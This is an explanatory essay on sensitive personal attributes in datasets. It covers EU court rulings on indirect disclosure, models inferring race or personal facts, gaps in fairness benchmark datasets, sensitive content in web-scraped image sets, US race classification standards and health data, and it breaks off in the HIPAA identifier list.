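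Norms can be bad, though. In a town where landlords have always told each other their tenants' ethnicity, telling one more landlord fits the local custom. Nissenbaum presumes that customary practices are acceptable, but only as a starting point. She argues that people should also judge a practice by its effects on those involved, including any harm, and by whether it serves the purposes of the setting. New practices raise another problem, because they may have no norms yet. Patients who gave their race at a hospital reception desk ten years ago probably had no expectation about its use in testing a prediction model.

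Solove and Nissenbaum agree that a column's sensitivity depends on more than the column itself. Neither offers much guidance to someone who has to classify many columns quickly, which is the best argument for keeping a list as a starting point.

### Facts that give away other facts

With any list of sensitive attributes, unlisted data can reveal a listed fact without stating it. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), addressed this problem in a case decided in August 2022. A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission put most of each declaration online, including the name of the person's spouse or partner. Names aren't on the Article 9 list, but a reader who sees that a male director's partner has a man's name can infer the sexual orientation of both.

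The wording of Article 9 left room for doubt because it bans using data "revealing" race, politics, religion or union membership, but data "concerning" health, sex life or sexual orientation. The judges accepted that "concerning" seems to call for a more direct link. On that reading, the ban would cover a surname that revealed someone's ethnic origin but not a partner's name that revealed their sexual orientation.

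The Court rejected that reading for two reasons. The GDPR's definition of health data uses the word "reveal", so the two words can't mark a sharp divide. The ban is also meant to give people strong protection where misuse would be especially serious, and it would fail to do so if indirect disclosure didn't count. The Court concluded that publishing data from which someone could deduce a person's sexual orientation counts as processing special category data.

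The CJEU's *Lindenapotheke* (2024) judgment applied the same reasoning to shopping. A German pharmacist had been selling pharmacy-only medicines on Amazon since 2017, including some that needed no prescription. Customers entered their names, addresses and order details, and a rival pharmacist sued because nobody had asked for their explicit consent to the use of health data. The Court held that the order information was health data because it links a person to a medicine, and so to whatever the medicine treats.

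Information from a medicine order counts as health data even if the customer is buying for someone else, such as a child or parent, according to the CJEU's press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-21/23* (2024). It is enough that the medicine is for the customer "with a certain degree of probability". The judges also refused to distinguish between types of medicine, so an order for hay fever tablets gets the same protection as one for emergency contraception. The Court's Advocate General, who advises it on cases, had reached the opposite conclusion, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Feeling unwell after the CJEU's Lindenapotheke decision*.

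### Reading race from X-rays, and personal facts from ordinary writing

In both court cases a person could make the deduction in a few seconds. Software can also make deductions that people can't.

The best-known example is *AI Recognition of Patient Race in Medical Imaging* (2022), by Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues. They trained ordinary image-recognition models to predict patients' recorded race from medical images, then tested the models on other images, including some from different hospitals. Doctors can't tell a patient's race from these images, but the models' AUC (where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms.

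The researchers found no simple explanation for how the models predicted race. Body-mass index predicted it with an AUC of only 0.55, and the patients' diseases and breast density each reached 0.61. The models could still predict race from images that the researchers had cropped, blurred or filtered, which suggests that no single feature reveals race and that removing the signal would be difficult.

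So a hospital that deletes its race column but keeps its X-rays still holds the information, though extracting it takes a model trained on images with race labels. The model's labels would also be unreliable for small groups. Suppose it correctly picks out 90% of a group's members and wrongly picks out 10% of everyone else, which is about what the better X-ray figures imply. If the group makes up 50 of 1,000 patients, the model picks out 45 of them and 95 others, so about two-thirds of the patients it assigns to the group don't belong to it.

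Ordinary writing can reveal personal attributes too. In *Beyond Memorization* (2024), Staab, Vero and colleagues collected 520 Reddit profiles and had people label each with as many of eight attributes as the comments allowed: age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status. They then gave the comments to large language models. The most accurate, GPT-4, matched the human label about 85% of the time on its first guess and about 95% of the time within three guesses. The researchers estimated that the models cost about a hundredth as much as human readers and took about 1/240 of the time.

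The human labels were partly guesses, so 85% measures agreement with careful readers rather than with the truth. How easy this has become matters more than how accurate it is. A determined person could always search a stranger's comments for clues, but now anyone can do it to thousands of strangers. GPT-4 is also years behind the current models. None of the eight attributes is on the Article 9 list, although place of birth often indicates ethnic origin.

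*Vectors Are Not Neutral* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that information about race can survive in the long lists of numbers a language model produces when it reads a document. Companies often store these lists to make searching easier. Liu, Qu and colleagues had a model process hospital notes, then trained simple classifiers to guess each patient's recorded race from the stored numbers alone. They used equal numbers from five racial groups, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The model never received the race field, though the notes are free text and may contain clues.

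Liu and colleagues also trained the model to remove race from one list of numbers it produces from a text, the list for the last piece of the text, and guesses of race from that list fell close to chance. Guesses from another list, the average over the whole text, stayed substantially better than chance. This matters for hospitals, which might lock up the notes but leave the numbers in a less protected system, assuming nobody can read them. Liu and colleagues advise checking the exact numbers that the organisation keeps, since a good result for one list doesn't carry over to another.

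### If everything can reveal something

Solove's main objection builds on findings like these. If data count as special category data whenever someone could deduce a listed fact from them, and machine learning can deduce such facts from most personal data, then nearly all personal data are special category data. The list then barely separates sensitive data from other personal data, and most organisations are unknowingly breaking the law every day.

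The CJEU has settled that indirect data count. It is less clear whether nearly all data would qualify, because "can reveal" might mean anything from a near-certain deduction to a slightly better guess. Staab and colleagues' models worked from a person's collected comments, and could have inferred much less from a single remark about the weather. A probability threshold would therefore weaken the objection considerably. But the judges in the medicines case set no threshold more precise than a "certain degree of probability". *GDPR Meets Unfair Competition Law*, a commentary on the ruling, describes the link between buyer and illness as weak and warns that the decision may deter businesses too much.

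Counting only data that directly state a listed fact would solve the problem of scope, but it would make the ban easy to evade. An advertiser who may not keep a list of gay customers could keep a list of customers' partners instead. A softer rule would count indirect data only when the organisation means to draw the inference. This seems fair to the pharmacist, who presumably just wanted to send out the right box, but it fails in the Lithuanian case. The ethics commission had no interest in anyone's sexual orientation, and the danger came from the unlimited number of strangers who could read its website.

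US states, by contrast, seem to be defining sensitive data more and more broadly, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Expanding Scope of “Sensitive Data” Across US State Privacy Laws*. This helps with omissions like immigration status, but it strengthens Solove's objection, since each added category is one more fact that other data can reveal.

EU law already uses Solove's remedy to some extent. In the Lithuanian case, the CJEU first asked whether publishing the declarations was proportionate, without relying on the Article 9 list. It considered how private the information was, how many people could see it and what publication achieved, and found that the website could have mentioned "a partner" and the partner's business interests without giving a name. This assessment of harm is convincing, but the EU's highest court took about two years to reach it for one website, and organisations have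 to make similar decisions about every table they keep.

The argument changes little for the hospital. Every row in its file is about a patient, so the whole file is health data with or without the race column. The argument matters more for a lender or an online shop, because its customer table almost certainly includes surnames and addresses, the two columns that the US method described earlier used to estimate race.

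## Which sensitive attributes datasets record, and which they leave out

Nobody can count the sensitive attributes in most datasets about people, because hospitals, lenders and police forces rarely publish theirs. The available counts cover public datasets, mostly ones researchers use to study whether machine-learning systems treat groups equally. These studies need data on group membership, so their datasets probably record sensitive attributes more often than most. Even so, they rarely record any besides sex, race and age.

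### Sex, race and age

In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) found 226 datasets in 558 articles on fair machine learning published from 2014 to June 2021. The three most used were Adult, COMPAS and German Credit. Adult, a table from a 1994 US government survey that researchers use to predict people's income, appeared 118 times. COMPAS, which covers people in one Florida county whom software had scored for their risk of reoffending, appeared 81 times. German Credit, a set of 1,000 loan records from the 1970s, appeared 35 times. More than 100 of the datasets appeared only once. Fabris and colleagues doubt that these three make good general tests of fairness, because the data are old and noisy, contain serious coding mistakes and come with artificial prediction tasks.

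Two other surveys show which attributes researchers study. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) describes 15 tabular datasets, each used in at least three papers, and lists the attributes that researchers treat as protected. *Fairness Testing* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022, since updated to 2023) covers 100 papers on ways of finding unequal treatment in software and counts how many studied each attribute.

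| Attribute | Tables that list it, of 15 (Le Quy and colleagues) | Papers that study it, of 100 (Chen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 12 | 89 |
| Race, ethnicity or skin tone | 7 | 57 |
| Age | 5 | 41 |
| Marital status | 2 | 1 |
| Religion | 0 | 3 |
| Disability | 0 | 2 |
| Sexual orientation | 0 | 2 |
| Political views | 0 | 2 |

The three papers on religion probably didn't use records of anyone's religion. Chen and colleagues also list public datasets for this kind of testing, and in all 21 that are tables, the sensitive attribute is sex, race or age. Religion comes up only in collections of text, such as Wikipedia comments for testing software that detects abuse, presumably because the comments mention religious groups. Several of the tables are medical, including one on heart disease, but in those the model predicts a person's health, and researchers check its predictions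 by sex, race or age.

A more recent collection is larger but not much more varied. *Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) introduces FairGround, a set of 44 tables with software that loads and prepares them consistently. By the paper's count, nearly 60% come from the United States. Many of the tables are also versions of the same data. Ten are versions of Folktables, a newer set of US census data meant to replace Adult. All four German tables are versions of German Credit, and the six Portuguese ones come from one bank's telemarketing records and one study of school grades. In total, the 44 tables come from 22 sources, three of which are artificial data.

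This lack of variety matters because a method that makes a model fairer for one attribute in one dataset, such as sex in Adult, may do little for another, such as religion in a hospital's records. The FairGround team tried seven such methods on 136 combinations of a dataset and one or more sensitive attributes. No method was consistently best, and many barely changed the results. How much a method helped depended partly on how easily a model could guess the sensitive attribute from the other columns.

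### Why religion and disability are missing

Simson and colleagues studied protected attributes in 36 tables and 280 uses of those tables across 142 articles. None of the tables records religion or political opinion, although all eight legal sources they consulted protect religion. Three tables have a column on disability or health conditions, but none of the articles used it as a protected attribute. Information about wealth or social background was more common, though researchers seldom checked whether a system treated poor people worse.

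The articles were from 2021 or earlier, so the researchers also looked at papers from two 2023 conferences. They found isolated experiments on disability, sexual orientation and property, but still none on religion.

The law explains part of the gap. The GDPR restricts the use of data on religion and health, and the Americans with Disabilities Act limits what US employers may ask about disability. But the GDPR also restricts data on race, and researchers have plenty of that, most of it American. One reason is that governments require organisations to collect some attributes and not others. A US law makes mortgage lenders report their applicants' race but not their religion, and Chen, Kallus and colleagues used the resulting data to test guesses of race. Many censuses don't ask about religion either.

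The effort of collecting data also affects which attributes datasets record. Disability covers so many conditions that a single yes-or-no column gives researchers little information, while a column for each condition would produce tiny groups. Simson and colleagues suggest asking people to donate such data, but they note that this requires an ethics review, advertising through organisations people trust, meaningful consent and a secure system that controls who can see the answers. Researchers can download the Adult dataset without doing any of this.

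Habit probably explains much of the rest. Researchers reuse the tables and attributes from earlier papers so they can compare new methods with older ones. Privacy law can't be the main reason wealth is neglected, since the GDPR list doesn't include it. In Adult, income is what the model predicts, and in lending, wealth is usually one of the inputs. Simson and colleagues add that people tend to think of wealth as earned, so treating the poor differently seems less like discrimination.

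Race can be a poor stand-in for religion, even though the two often go together. In the United States, for example, official statistics have long counted people of Middle Eastern and North African origin as white. A check by race would put Muslims of these origins in the same group as the white majority, so the group's average could hide any unfair treatment of them.

### Groups that researchers delete

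Researchers may remove groups that a dataset records. The race column in COMPAS has six values: African-American, Asian, Caucasian, Hispanic, Native American and Other. Simson and colleagues found 69 articles that used the dataset, and could work out how 59 of them had handled race. Of these, 38 dropped some of the groups, most often keeping only African-American and Caucasian people. Another 20 merged groups, for example into "African-American" and "Other", and one kept the column as it was. Only two groups were left in 53 of the 59 articles. Only the article that kept the column unchanged treated Asian and Native American people as groups of their own.

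Error rates for very small groups are unreliable, but COMPAS has several hundred Hispanic people, so this is a weak reason for dropping them. Simson and colleagues suspect that convenience is part of the reason, because many methods for making models fairer are simpler to use with two groups. They would prefer researchers to keep the small groups and report how uncertain the results for them are.

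Some researchers have also used an attribute that the dataset doesn't record. Ten of the 22 papers on German Credit that Simson and colleagues checked report taking each borrower's sex from the data. Ulrike Grömping showed in 2019 that nobody can reliably recover a borrower's sex from the dataset, though many people believe that one of the columns gives it. Le Quy and colleagues mistakenly list sex as an attribute of German Credit, as do Chen and colleagues, so the 12 in the table above should be 11.

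Even when the attribute is real, small choices about how to use it can change the results. Nine of the articles used the Portuguese bank's telemarketing data, prepared in seven ways. They differed in which version of the file they used and in whether the protected attribute was age, job or marital status. Those that used age split it into two groups in three ways. Simson and colleagues trained 13 models on each version and ranked them, first by how well they predicted which customers would open a deposit, and then by how equal their errors were between groups.

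Model rankings by performance were mostly similar across versions, with an average correlation of 0.75, where 1 means an identical order. Rankings by fairness were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.04. In one run, the second-fairest model under one version was the second-least fair under another. Two papers could therefore test the same models on what seems to be the same dataset and recommend opposite choices. Readers couldn't always tell why, because 9% of the experiments that the researchers examined didn't give enough information to identify the protected attribute.

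### Sensitive data without a column

Unlike a table, a dataset copied from the web has no columns showing what its creators decided to record, and it includes sensitive information along with everything else. DataComp CommonPool, which researchers released in April 2023 for training image models, lists the captions and web addresses of 12.8 billion images from web snapshots dating from 2014 to 2022. Users download the images themselves. By 2025, people had downloaded the dataset and its smaller versions more than two million times. Its creators wrote in the datasheet that "it is highly likely that there is sensitive data in the dataset", but they couldn't inspect billions of images to determine how much.

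For *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) examined a random thousandth of the CommonPool dataset, or 12.8 million image-caption pairs. They used one program to read text inside the images and another to flag names in that text and in the captions. They then searched for words about religion, race or ethnicity, and sexual orientation, and checked the matches by hand because the software made many mistakes. They found 81 cases that linked a full name to a race or ethnicity, 42 that linked one to a religion, and 22 that identified a named person as LGBTQ+.

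If the sample is typical, the whole collection has about a thousand times as many, or roughly 81,000, 42,000 and 22,000. The true numbers are probably higher, because the search covered only English words and two-word names. However, many of the cases involved celebrities or religious leaders whose race or religion was already well known.

Others were private people. One caption named a high school student in a photograph from a queer event, which the student had given to a news site for an article. By Nissenbaum's account of privacy, the student's agreement covered readers of that article but didn't extend to a company training an image model.

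Job applications revealed more about each person. Hong and colleagues searched for words such as "resume" and narrowed the results in stages:

1. The search matched 3,770 images, and 3,634 of them were still available to download.
2. Of those, 805 were legible and didn't look fake.
3. For 168 of the 805, the researchers found a profile or news story online that matched the name and at least three other details, such as a job title or a university.

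From the 168, they estimated that the full collection contains between 136,000 and 200,000 résumés of people they could have traced in this way. Some of the 168 gave the person's religion, race, disability or criminal record, and some also gave facts about relatives, such as children's dates of birth.

To protect people, CommonPool's creators used software to find faces so that the download program could blur them. To see how many it missed, Hong and colleagues ran a commercial face detector on 100,000 of the images. It found faces in 1,445 images where the original software had found none. The researchers checked them all and found that 854 showed real human faces, while the rest were drawings or errors. At that rate, they estimated that the full 12.8 billion images include about 109 million such images, or 100 to 119 million allowing for chance. Most of the missed faces were too small to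 recognise easily. Users can also switch off the blurring, and the file that marks where to blur shows anyone where the faces are.

Sensitive data of this kind puts people at risk without helping an auditor much, because about 81,000 images that happen to come with a named person's race can't show who is in the rest of the 12.8 billion. In tests by CommonPool's creators, models trained on the blurred images could still guess race and gender better than chance, so they learn something about these attributes even though no one has labelled them.

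### How often documentation mentions sensitive data

Users of a dataset with no column list depend on its documentation. Many public datasets are on Hugging Face, a website where developers share datasets and models. Its documentation template, called a dataset card, has a field for "Personal and Sensitive Information". *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024) analysed 7,433 of these cards. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86.0% had all five main sections of the template, compared with 7.9% of datasets that nobody had downloaded. The researchers used software to detect sections by their titles, so these figures are weak evidence of what people had written under them.

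*The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) examined the content of 321 cards. The section describing the dataset had at least some content in 68% of them, but the section on how the dataset was created, where the template asks about sensitive information, had some in only 17%. The section on things to consider before using the data had some in 9%. This suggests that most cards contain no answer to the question about sensitive data. Only 12% recorded who had labelled the data, so a user often can't tell whether a race label came from the person described or from a stranger looking at a photograph.

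The person writing the documentation may leave a question blank because they don't know the answer. *MT-Adapted Datasheets for Datasets* (2020) adapted the datasheet for machine translation, where the person filling it in is often a user of the dataset and not its creator. It merged the questions about subpopulations, identifiable people and sensitive data into one, which the person answers with only the details they know.

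*TEDI* (2025), a newer checklist for comparing dataset documentation, also covers whether the documentation gives the proportion of privacy-sensitive content. CommonPool's datasheet describes such content only as likely. Hong and colleagues checked thousands of images by hand and could still estimate only the minimum amount.

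## Race and ethnicity labels

A column headed "race" may record people's own answers in one dataset and a clerk's impression, ancestry or skin tone in another. Venkataramani, Manski and Mullahy (2025), in *Prediction with Differential Covariate Classification*, point out that medical researchers and clinics often classify patients differently. Even when both use the label "White", they may mean different things by it.

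### One person, several labels

Take an invented patient whose father is a Black Dominican and whose mother's family came from Lebanon. She has light brown skin.

| What the column records | Her entry |
|---|---|
| Her own answer on a 1997-style US federal form | Hispanic in one question, Black and White in the next |
| Her own answer on a 2024-style form | Hispanic, Black and Middle Eastern, or perhaps just Hispanic |
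| A receptionist's impression | Hispanic, Black or White, depending on the receptionist |
| Ancestry | Dominican and Lebanese |
| Skin tone | Light brown |

None of these entries is a mistake, as a mistyped age would be. Venkataramani and colleagues don't assume that each person has one true race.

The kind of race label a dataset needs depends on what someone wants to find out. In *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Hanna, Denton and colleagues argue that race has several dimensions and that researchers should choose among them deliberately. A hospital checking whether its nurses underrate Black patients would need to know how the nurses saw each patient. A study of an inherited disease would need ancestry, for which a broad racial label is a crude substitute. This is one reason doctors argue about race in clinical formulas. Most hospitals use one column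 for all these purposes, often without recording who filled it in.

### The US federal categories

Many race columns in American datasets follow Statistical Policy Directive No. 15, a standard that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, sets for federal agencies. OMB wrote it in 1977, largely because agencies needed comparable figures to carry out new duties to enforce civil rights laws. It has revised the standard twice.

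| | 1977 | 1997 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | Four races | Five races | Seven "race and/or ethnicity" categories |
| Hispanic origin | Usually a separate question | Usually a separate question | One of the seven |
| More than one race | Not allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| A person of Lebanese origin | White | White | Middle Eastern or North African |

The 1977 version instructed agencies to record people of mixed origin under the category that best matched how their community saw them. Since 1997, people have been able to choose more than one category themselves.

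OMB (2024) explains the reasons for the latest revision. In the 2020 census, 43.5% of the people who identified as Hispanic either gave no race or were counted only as "Some Other Race". The race question didn't fit these people, who numbered more than 23 million. When the Census Bureau tested a single combined race and ethnicity question on a sample of 1.2 million homes in 2015, far fewer Hispanic people chose "Some Other Race".

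Some people worried that the combined question would lead Afro-Latinos to tick only "Hispanic or Latino", which would shrink the count of Black people. The 2015 test found no significant difference in the number of Afro-Latinos. But in later interviews, about half of the Afro-Latino participants ticked only "Hispanic or Latino", although they had also ticked "Black or African American" when they signed up for the study. OMB adopted the combined question anyway and listed the problem for further research.

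Commenters also asked OMB to include Armenians, Somalis and Sudanese people by name in the new Middle Eastern or North African category. But in the 2015 test, most people who identified with one of those groups didn't choose the category when the form offered it. OMB left all three out of its examples, and the standard lists Somalis under "Black or African American".

Such choices can greatly change a group's measured size. *How Many People in the U.S. Are Middle Eastern or North African?* (Meguerditchian, 2026) gives estimates for 2024 from 3.1 million to 5.2 million, depending on how researchers count ancestry, race and language. The number of Americans reporting two or more races rose from 9 million in 2010 to 33.8 million in 2020. Contreras (2026) reports in *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline* that the Census Bureau attributes a substantial share of that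 rise to changes in how it asked the question and processed the answers.

OMB describes its categories as sociopolitical constructs that don't define race biologically or genetically. It tells agencies to let people identify themselves wherever possible. Agencies that publish survey results must report whether people answered for themselves or someone else answered for them.

### Where the 2024 standard stands in late 2026

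The 2024 standard is formally in force, but the Census Bureau has not used it. In September 2025, OMB (2025) confirmed that the revisions "continue to be in effect" but gave agencies six more months, until September 2029, to bring existing forms into line. New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) reported that by December officials were publicly considering not using the new categories at all. In March 2026, OMB (2026) gave agencies another year, until March 2027, to submit plans for the change.

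In a notice dated May 11, the Census Bureau announced that its American Community Survey, which samples households every year, would keep the 1997 categories. As recently as April, the bureau had indicated that the 2027 survey would use the new categories, according to TPM's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection on Race and Ethnicity* (2026).

In September 2026 the US Census Bureau proposed dropping race and ethnicity from the 2030 census form. Every census since 1790 has asked about race in some form. The proposed rule, *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026), argues that the census exists to divide seats in Congress among the states and should otherwise be "colorblind". The public could comment until November 2. Of 52,424 comments published by mid-October, 86% opposed the proposal as a whole, though commenters are not a representative sample of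 the public.

Under the proposal, the bureau could still ask about race in other surveys and take it from existing government records. According to Contreras, civil rights advocates object that using records would let the government decide people's race for them. The bureau hasn't explained whether records would replace people's own answers, or how it would otherwise produce detailed counts.

### Old findings and new categories

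Government datasets will therefore mix two sets of categories for some years, and readers may learn very little about a group in one set from a finding about a group in the other. Venkataramani and colleagues calculate how little, using an invented case. Researchers use the 1997 categories to follow 1,000 people labelled White, and 200 of them (20%) develop a disease. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 would have chosen "Middle Eastern or North African" if the form had offered it. A doctor now wants to know the disease rate for a patient who ticks that box.

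Anywhere from none to all of the 50 people in the new category could be among the 200 who fell ill, so their rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. For the other 950 people, the rate must be between 15.8% (150 people) and 21.1% (200 people). The old research is therefore still useful for the large group, but it provides almost no information about the small group that the new category was meant to make visible.

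Venkataramani and colleagues suggest asking the same people both the old and new questions during a changeover and recording their outcomes. Without such data, researchers can assume that the two groups' rates differ by no more than some limit. This narrows the range of possible values, but the result is only as credible as the assumed limit.

### How well race labels agree

When two people label the same photographs, some of their labels will match by luck. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, allows for this. It takes the share of cases on which the labels match, subtracts the share expected by chance, and divides the result by the largest value it could have had:

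kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two people each label 90% of the photographs White and the rest Black. By chance alone they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. If they actually agree on 85%, kappa is only (0.85 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17.

The race recorded in official health records mostly matches patients' own answers, except for some of the smaller groups. *Validity of Race and Ethnicity Codes in Medicare Administrative Data* (Jarrín, Nyandege and colleagues, 2020) compared the race that home care patients reported during visits with the race in the files of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for people over 65. Agreement was high for White and Black patients but poor for American Indians and Alaska Natives.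 Someone using these files to check how the health system treats Native patients could miss many of them or include others by mistake.

The problem is worse in face datasets, because their labels usually come from someone looking at a picture. In *One Label, One Billion Faces* (2021), Khan and Fu tested whether datasets that use the same racial categories mean the same thing by them. They trained a separate classifier on each dataset and compared how the classifiers labelled the same photographs. The classifiers often disagreed, which suggests that the datasets don't share one meaning for labels such as "Asian" or "White".

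Khan and Fu found that racial categories differed substantially between face datasets, some more than others. They also found signs that the categories encode stereotypes, since members of an ethnic group who didn't look typical of a category tended to fall outside it. Two auditors could therefore test the same face-recognition system on "Asian" faces from two datasets and get different error rates because the label covers different kinds of people in each.

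### Labelling the people in LAION-400M

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) is the largest attempt to add race labels to an existing dataset. LAION-400M is a list of about 400 million captioned images from the web, which developers use to train image models. Like CommonPool, it has no column for race or gender. The researchers wanted to know which groups appear in it, what the captions associate them with, and whether models trained on it learn those associations.

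They worked from the 375.7 million images that were still online in September 2022, and labelled them in stages:

1. Software drew 276.8 million boxes around people. In a check of 200 images, the boxes were right in 82.5%.
2. The researchers dropped boxes with a side under 30 pixels, because software could no longer judge gender reliably in them. This left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images.
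3. To train a race classifier, they searched captions for countries and other terms linked to seven groups. Three AI models then labelled a million images per group, and the researchers drew their training examples from the images on which all three agreed.
4. The finished classifier gave every box one of the seven labels or "unclear". A similar classifier labelled gender.

The race classifier matched the label for 87.4% of the images held back for testing. This probably overstates its accuracy on other images, because three models had already agreed about every test image. Training on such images may also teach the classifier to recognise people who look typical of a group, which is the problem Khan and Fu found.

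The seven race and ethnicity labels are Black, East Asian, Hispanic, Middle Eastern, South Asian, Southeast Asian and White. Native Americans and Pacific Islanders have no label of their own, and each person can have only one label.

Two people then labelled 648 of the images by hand, and their agreement on race, corrected for chance (kappa), was 0.654. With eight labels used about equally often, they would match by chance one time in eight, so they agreed on roughly 70% of the images. They often disagreed about who was White, Latino or Middle Eastern, and about who was East Asian or Southeast Asian. Agreement on web photographs in general is probably lower, because the researchers chose the 648 images to include many that the classifier had been willing to label.

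The classifier's average kappa with the two people was 0.638, nearly as high as the two people's kappa with each other. So it was about as good as another person at guessing how people would see the photographs. Nobody knows how well its labels matched how the people in the photographs would have described themselves.

### What the LAION labels revealed

About 42% of the boxes showed men and 35% women. About 28% showed people the classifier labelled White, roughly four times as many as Black, the next largest racial group. More than half were labelled "unclear" for race, so the findings about race cover fewer than half of the people.

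Girrbach and colleagues then selected images whose captions contained any of 63 words related to crime. They compared each group's share of these images with its share of the dataset. In the table, +100% would mean that a group's share of these images was twice its share of the dataset.

| Group, as labelled by the classifiers | Change in share among images with crime words |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
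| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| East Asian | −22% |
| White | −22% |

People labelled Middle Eastern were about three times as common in these images as in the dataset overall. Among the non-neutral captions of images showing them, 40% were negative, the highest share of any group.

The labelling may have inflated the Middle Eastern figure. The researchers found the training images partly by searching for place names, and many captions that name Middle Eastern countries presumably come from the news. A classifier trained on these images could learn to label people as Middle Eastern based on clothing that is common in news photographs, and news captions mention crime more often than most. The researchers noticed that their gender classifier sometimes relied on clothing when the person was barely visible, but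 they don't report testing whether a similar effect skewed the results for race and crime words.

The last part of the study looked for a link between gender imbalances in the dataset and in the models. For each of 2,261 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor", the researchers took the images whose captions contained the word and calculated what share showed women, leaving out images with both men and women. They then measured the same tendency in two kinds of model. For CLIP, which scores how well a text matches an image, they compared how strongly it matched the word with pictures of women and with pictures of men. For Stable Diffusion, which makes images from text, they requested pictures of, for example, a sailor and counted the women.

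Words associated with men in the captions tended to be associated with men in the models. A linear fit accounted for between 57% and 71% of the variation between words for CLIP, depending on which pictures the researchers used, and about 64% for Stable Diffusion. They summarise this as 60–70% of gender bias, but they didn't train a model on a corrected dataset, so it doesn't follow that fixing the captions would remove that much. The versions of Stable Diffusion they tested had also been trained on a larger, related collection, which they assume is similar.

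For race, the same analysis was inconclusive because the words appeared too rarely with people who weren't white. The study found a strong association between some racial groups and crime in the data, but it doesn't show how much of that association ends up in the models.

Tens of millions of people now have a race label that they never saw or agreed to. Because of the risk of profiling, Girrbach and colleagues share the labels only on request, with people who accept their terms. But they publicly release the automatically generated descriptions of each person, and one of their examples describes someone in "traditional Middle Eastern attire". Anyone could search the descriptions for such phrases without requesting the labels.

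### Do race labels make race look natural?

Critics of race labels argue that datasets make race look like a natural kind, a grouping that exists whatever people think of it, such as a chemical element. People made racial categories, changed them and used them to rank each other, but a dataset stores race next to age and height, as if it were a fixed property of the person. Anyone who finds a gap between groups may then look for its cause in the people and overlook how institutions have treated them.

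Hanna and colleagues criticise research on fair algorithms for treating race as a fixed attribute, which they think hides the role of institutions. Wang describes how papers typically use a single letter for "the protected attribute (e.g., race or gender)" and label one group privileged and the rest unprivileged. Wang adds that most of this research uses only the categories Black and White, and has no settled way to handle people who are both.

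Some readers, though not all, seem likely to conclude from recorded race labels that races are natural categories. For example, they could easily take the finding that software can predict patients' recorded race from X-rays as proof that race is biological. The finding shows only that the label correlates with something in the images. Similarly, a doctor can sometimes guess a patient's job from their hands, although occupations are not natural categories.

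In *Racial Categories in Machine Learning* (2019), Benthall and Haynes accept much of the critique but also see a problem with deleting the labels. They argue that building systems with racial categories helps perpetuate those categories, but that ignoring them lets inequality continue unmeasured and unseen.

The usual reply to critics of recording race is that a hospital can't check for unequal treatment by race without a record of it. A category that people invented can still affect how they live, as citizenship does. Lawyers need race data too. MALDEF (2026), a Latino civil rights organisation, told the Census Bureau that its voting-rights cases depend on reliable census figures. A member of the committee behind the 2024 standard told TPM that federal race data had revealed that fewer Black and Latino people were receiving food assistance than the number who qualified would suggest.

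Some conservatives draw the opposite conclusion from a similar premise. The Center for Renewing America, a think tank founded by OMB's current director, called the 2024 standard "a more elaborate apparatus for classifying citizens by race" and the foundation of state racism. Some countries avoid racial statistics partly because they distrust official classification. The two sides disagree about whether racism depends on official categories. If it does, removing them should weaken it, but a landlord can turn people away because of how they look without using official categories, and this is harder to show without the data.

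Benthall and Haynes propose a way around the dilemma that doesn't require official race labels. Software would look for patterns of segregation in the data, such as groups of people who live apart from each other, and developers would then make the system treat those groups more equally. This could work where racism operates mainly through segregated neighbourhoods and schools. It would do less for a Black patient in a mostly white suburb, because the software would group the patient with the neighbours, while a nurse might treat the patient differently from them. To learn whether the groups were related to race, the developers would have to compare them with race labels for at least some people.

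The reply to the critics justifies recording some category when measuring unequal treatment, but it doesn't settle which label to record. The critics' advice on that choice is useful even to people who reject their conclusion. A hospital could name its columns "race, patient's own answer, 2024 categories" and "race, as the triage nurse saw it". The second would be awkward to collect, and some nurses would object to filling it in, but it bears more directly on how nurses treat patients, and few people would mistake it for a biological fact.

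## Health data

Health datasets contain diagnoses, prescriptions, test results, scans and insurance claims, along with private information that patients tell doctors because their treatment depends on it. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) lists four main sources of these data: medical care, public health monitoring such as cancer screening, research studies, and products like fitness trackers and home genetic tests.

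A leaked diagnosis of HIV or an inherited disease can't be replaced the way a leaked password can. An employer who learns of an illness may decide not to hire the person, and a life insurer may charge more. US law bars health insurers from using genetic information to set premiums, but the ban doesn't cover life insurers. A genetic test result also reveals something about the person's parents and children, who may never have agreed to a test. Governments can also use health records for other purposes. US immigration officials, for example, have sought Medicaid records to find people to deport.

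### Removing identities under HIPAA

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), a US law of 1996, limits what hospitals, doctors and health insurers may do with patients' information. The limits no longer apply once an organisation has de-identified the data, meaning that nobody could reasonably use it to identify a patient. One way is to have a qualified expert confirm that the risk of identification is very small. The other, called Safe Harbor, is to remove 18 kinds of identifier. The full list is in eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, part of the US government's online edition of its regulations. In shortened form, the organisation removes:

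- names, full-face photographs, fingerprints and voice prints
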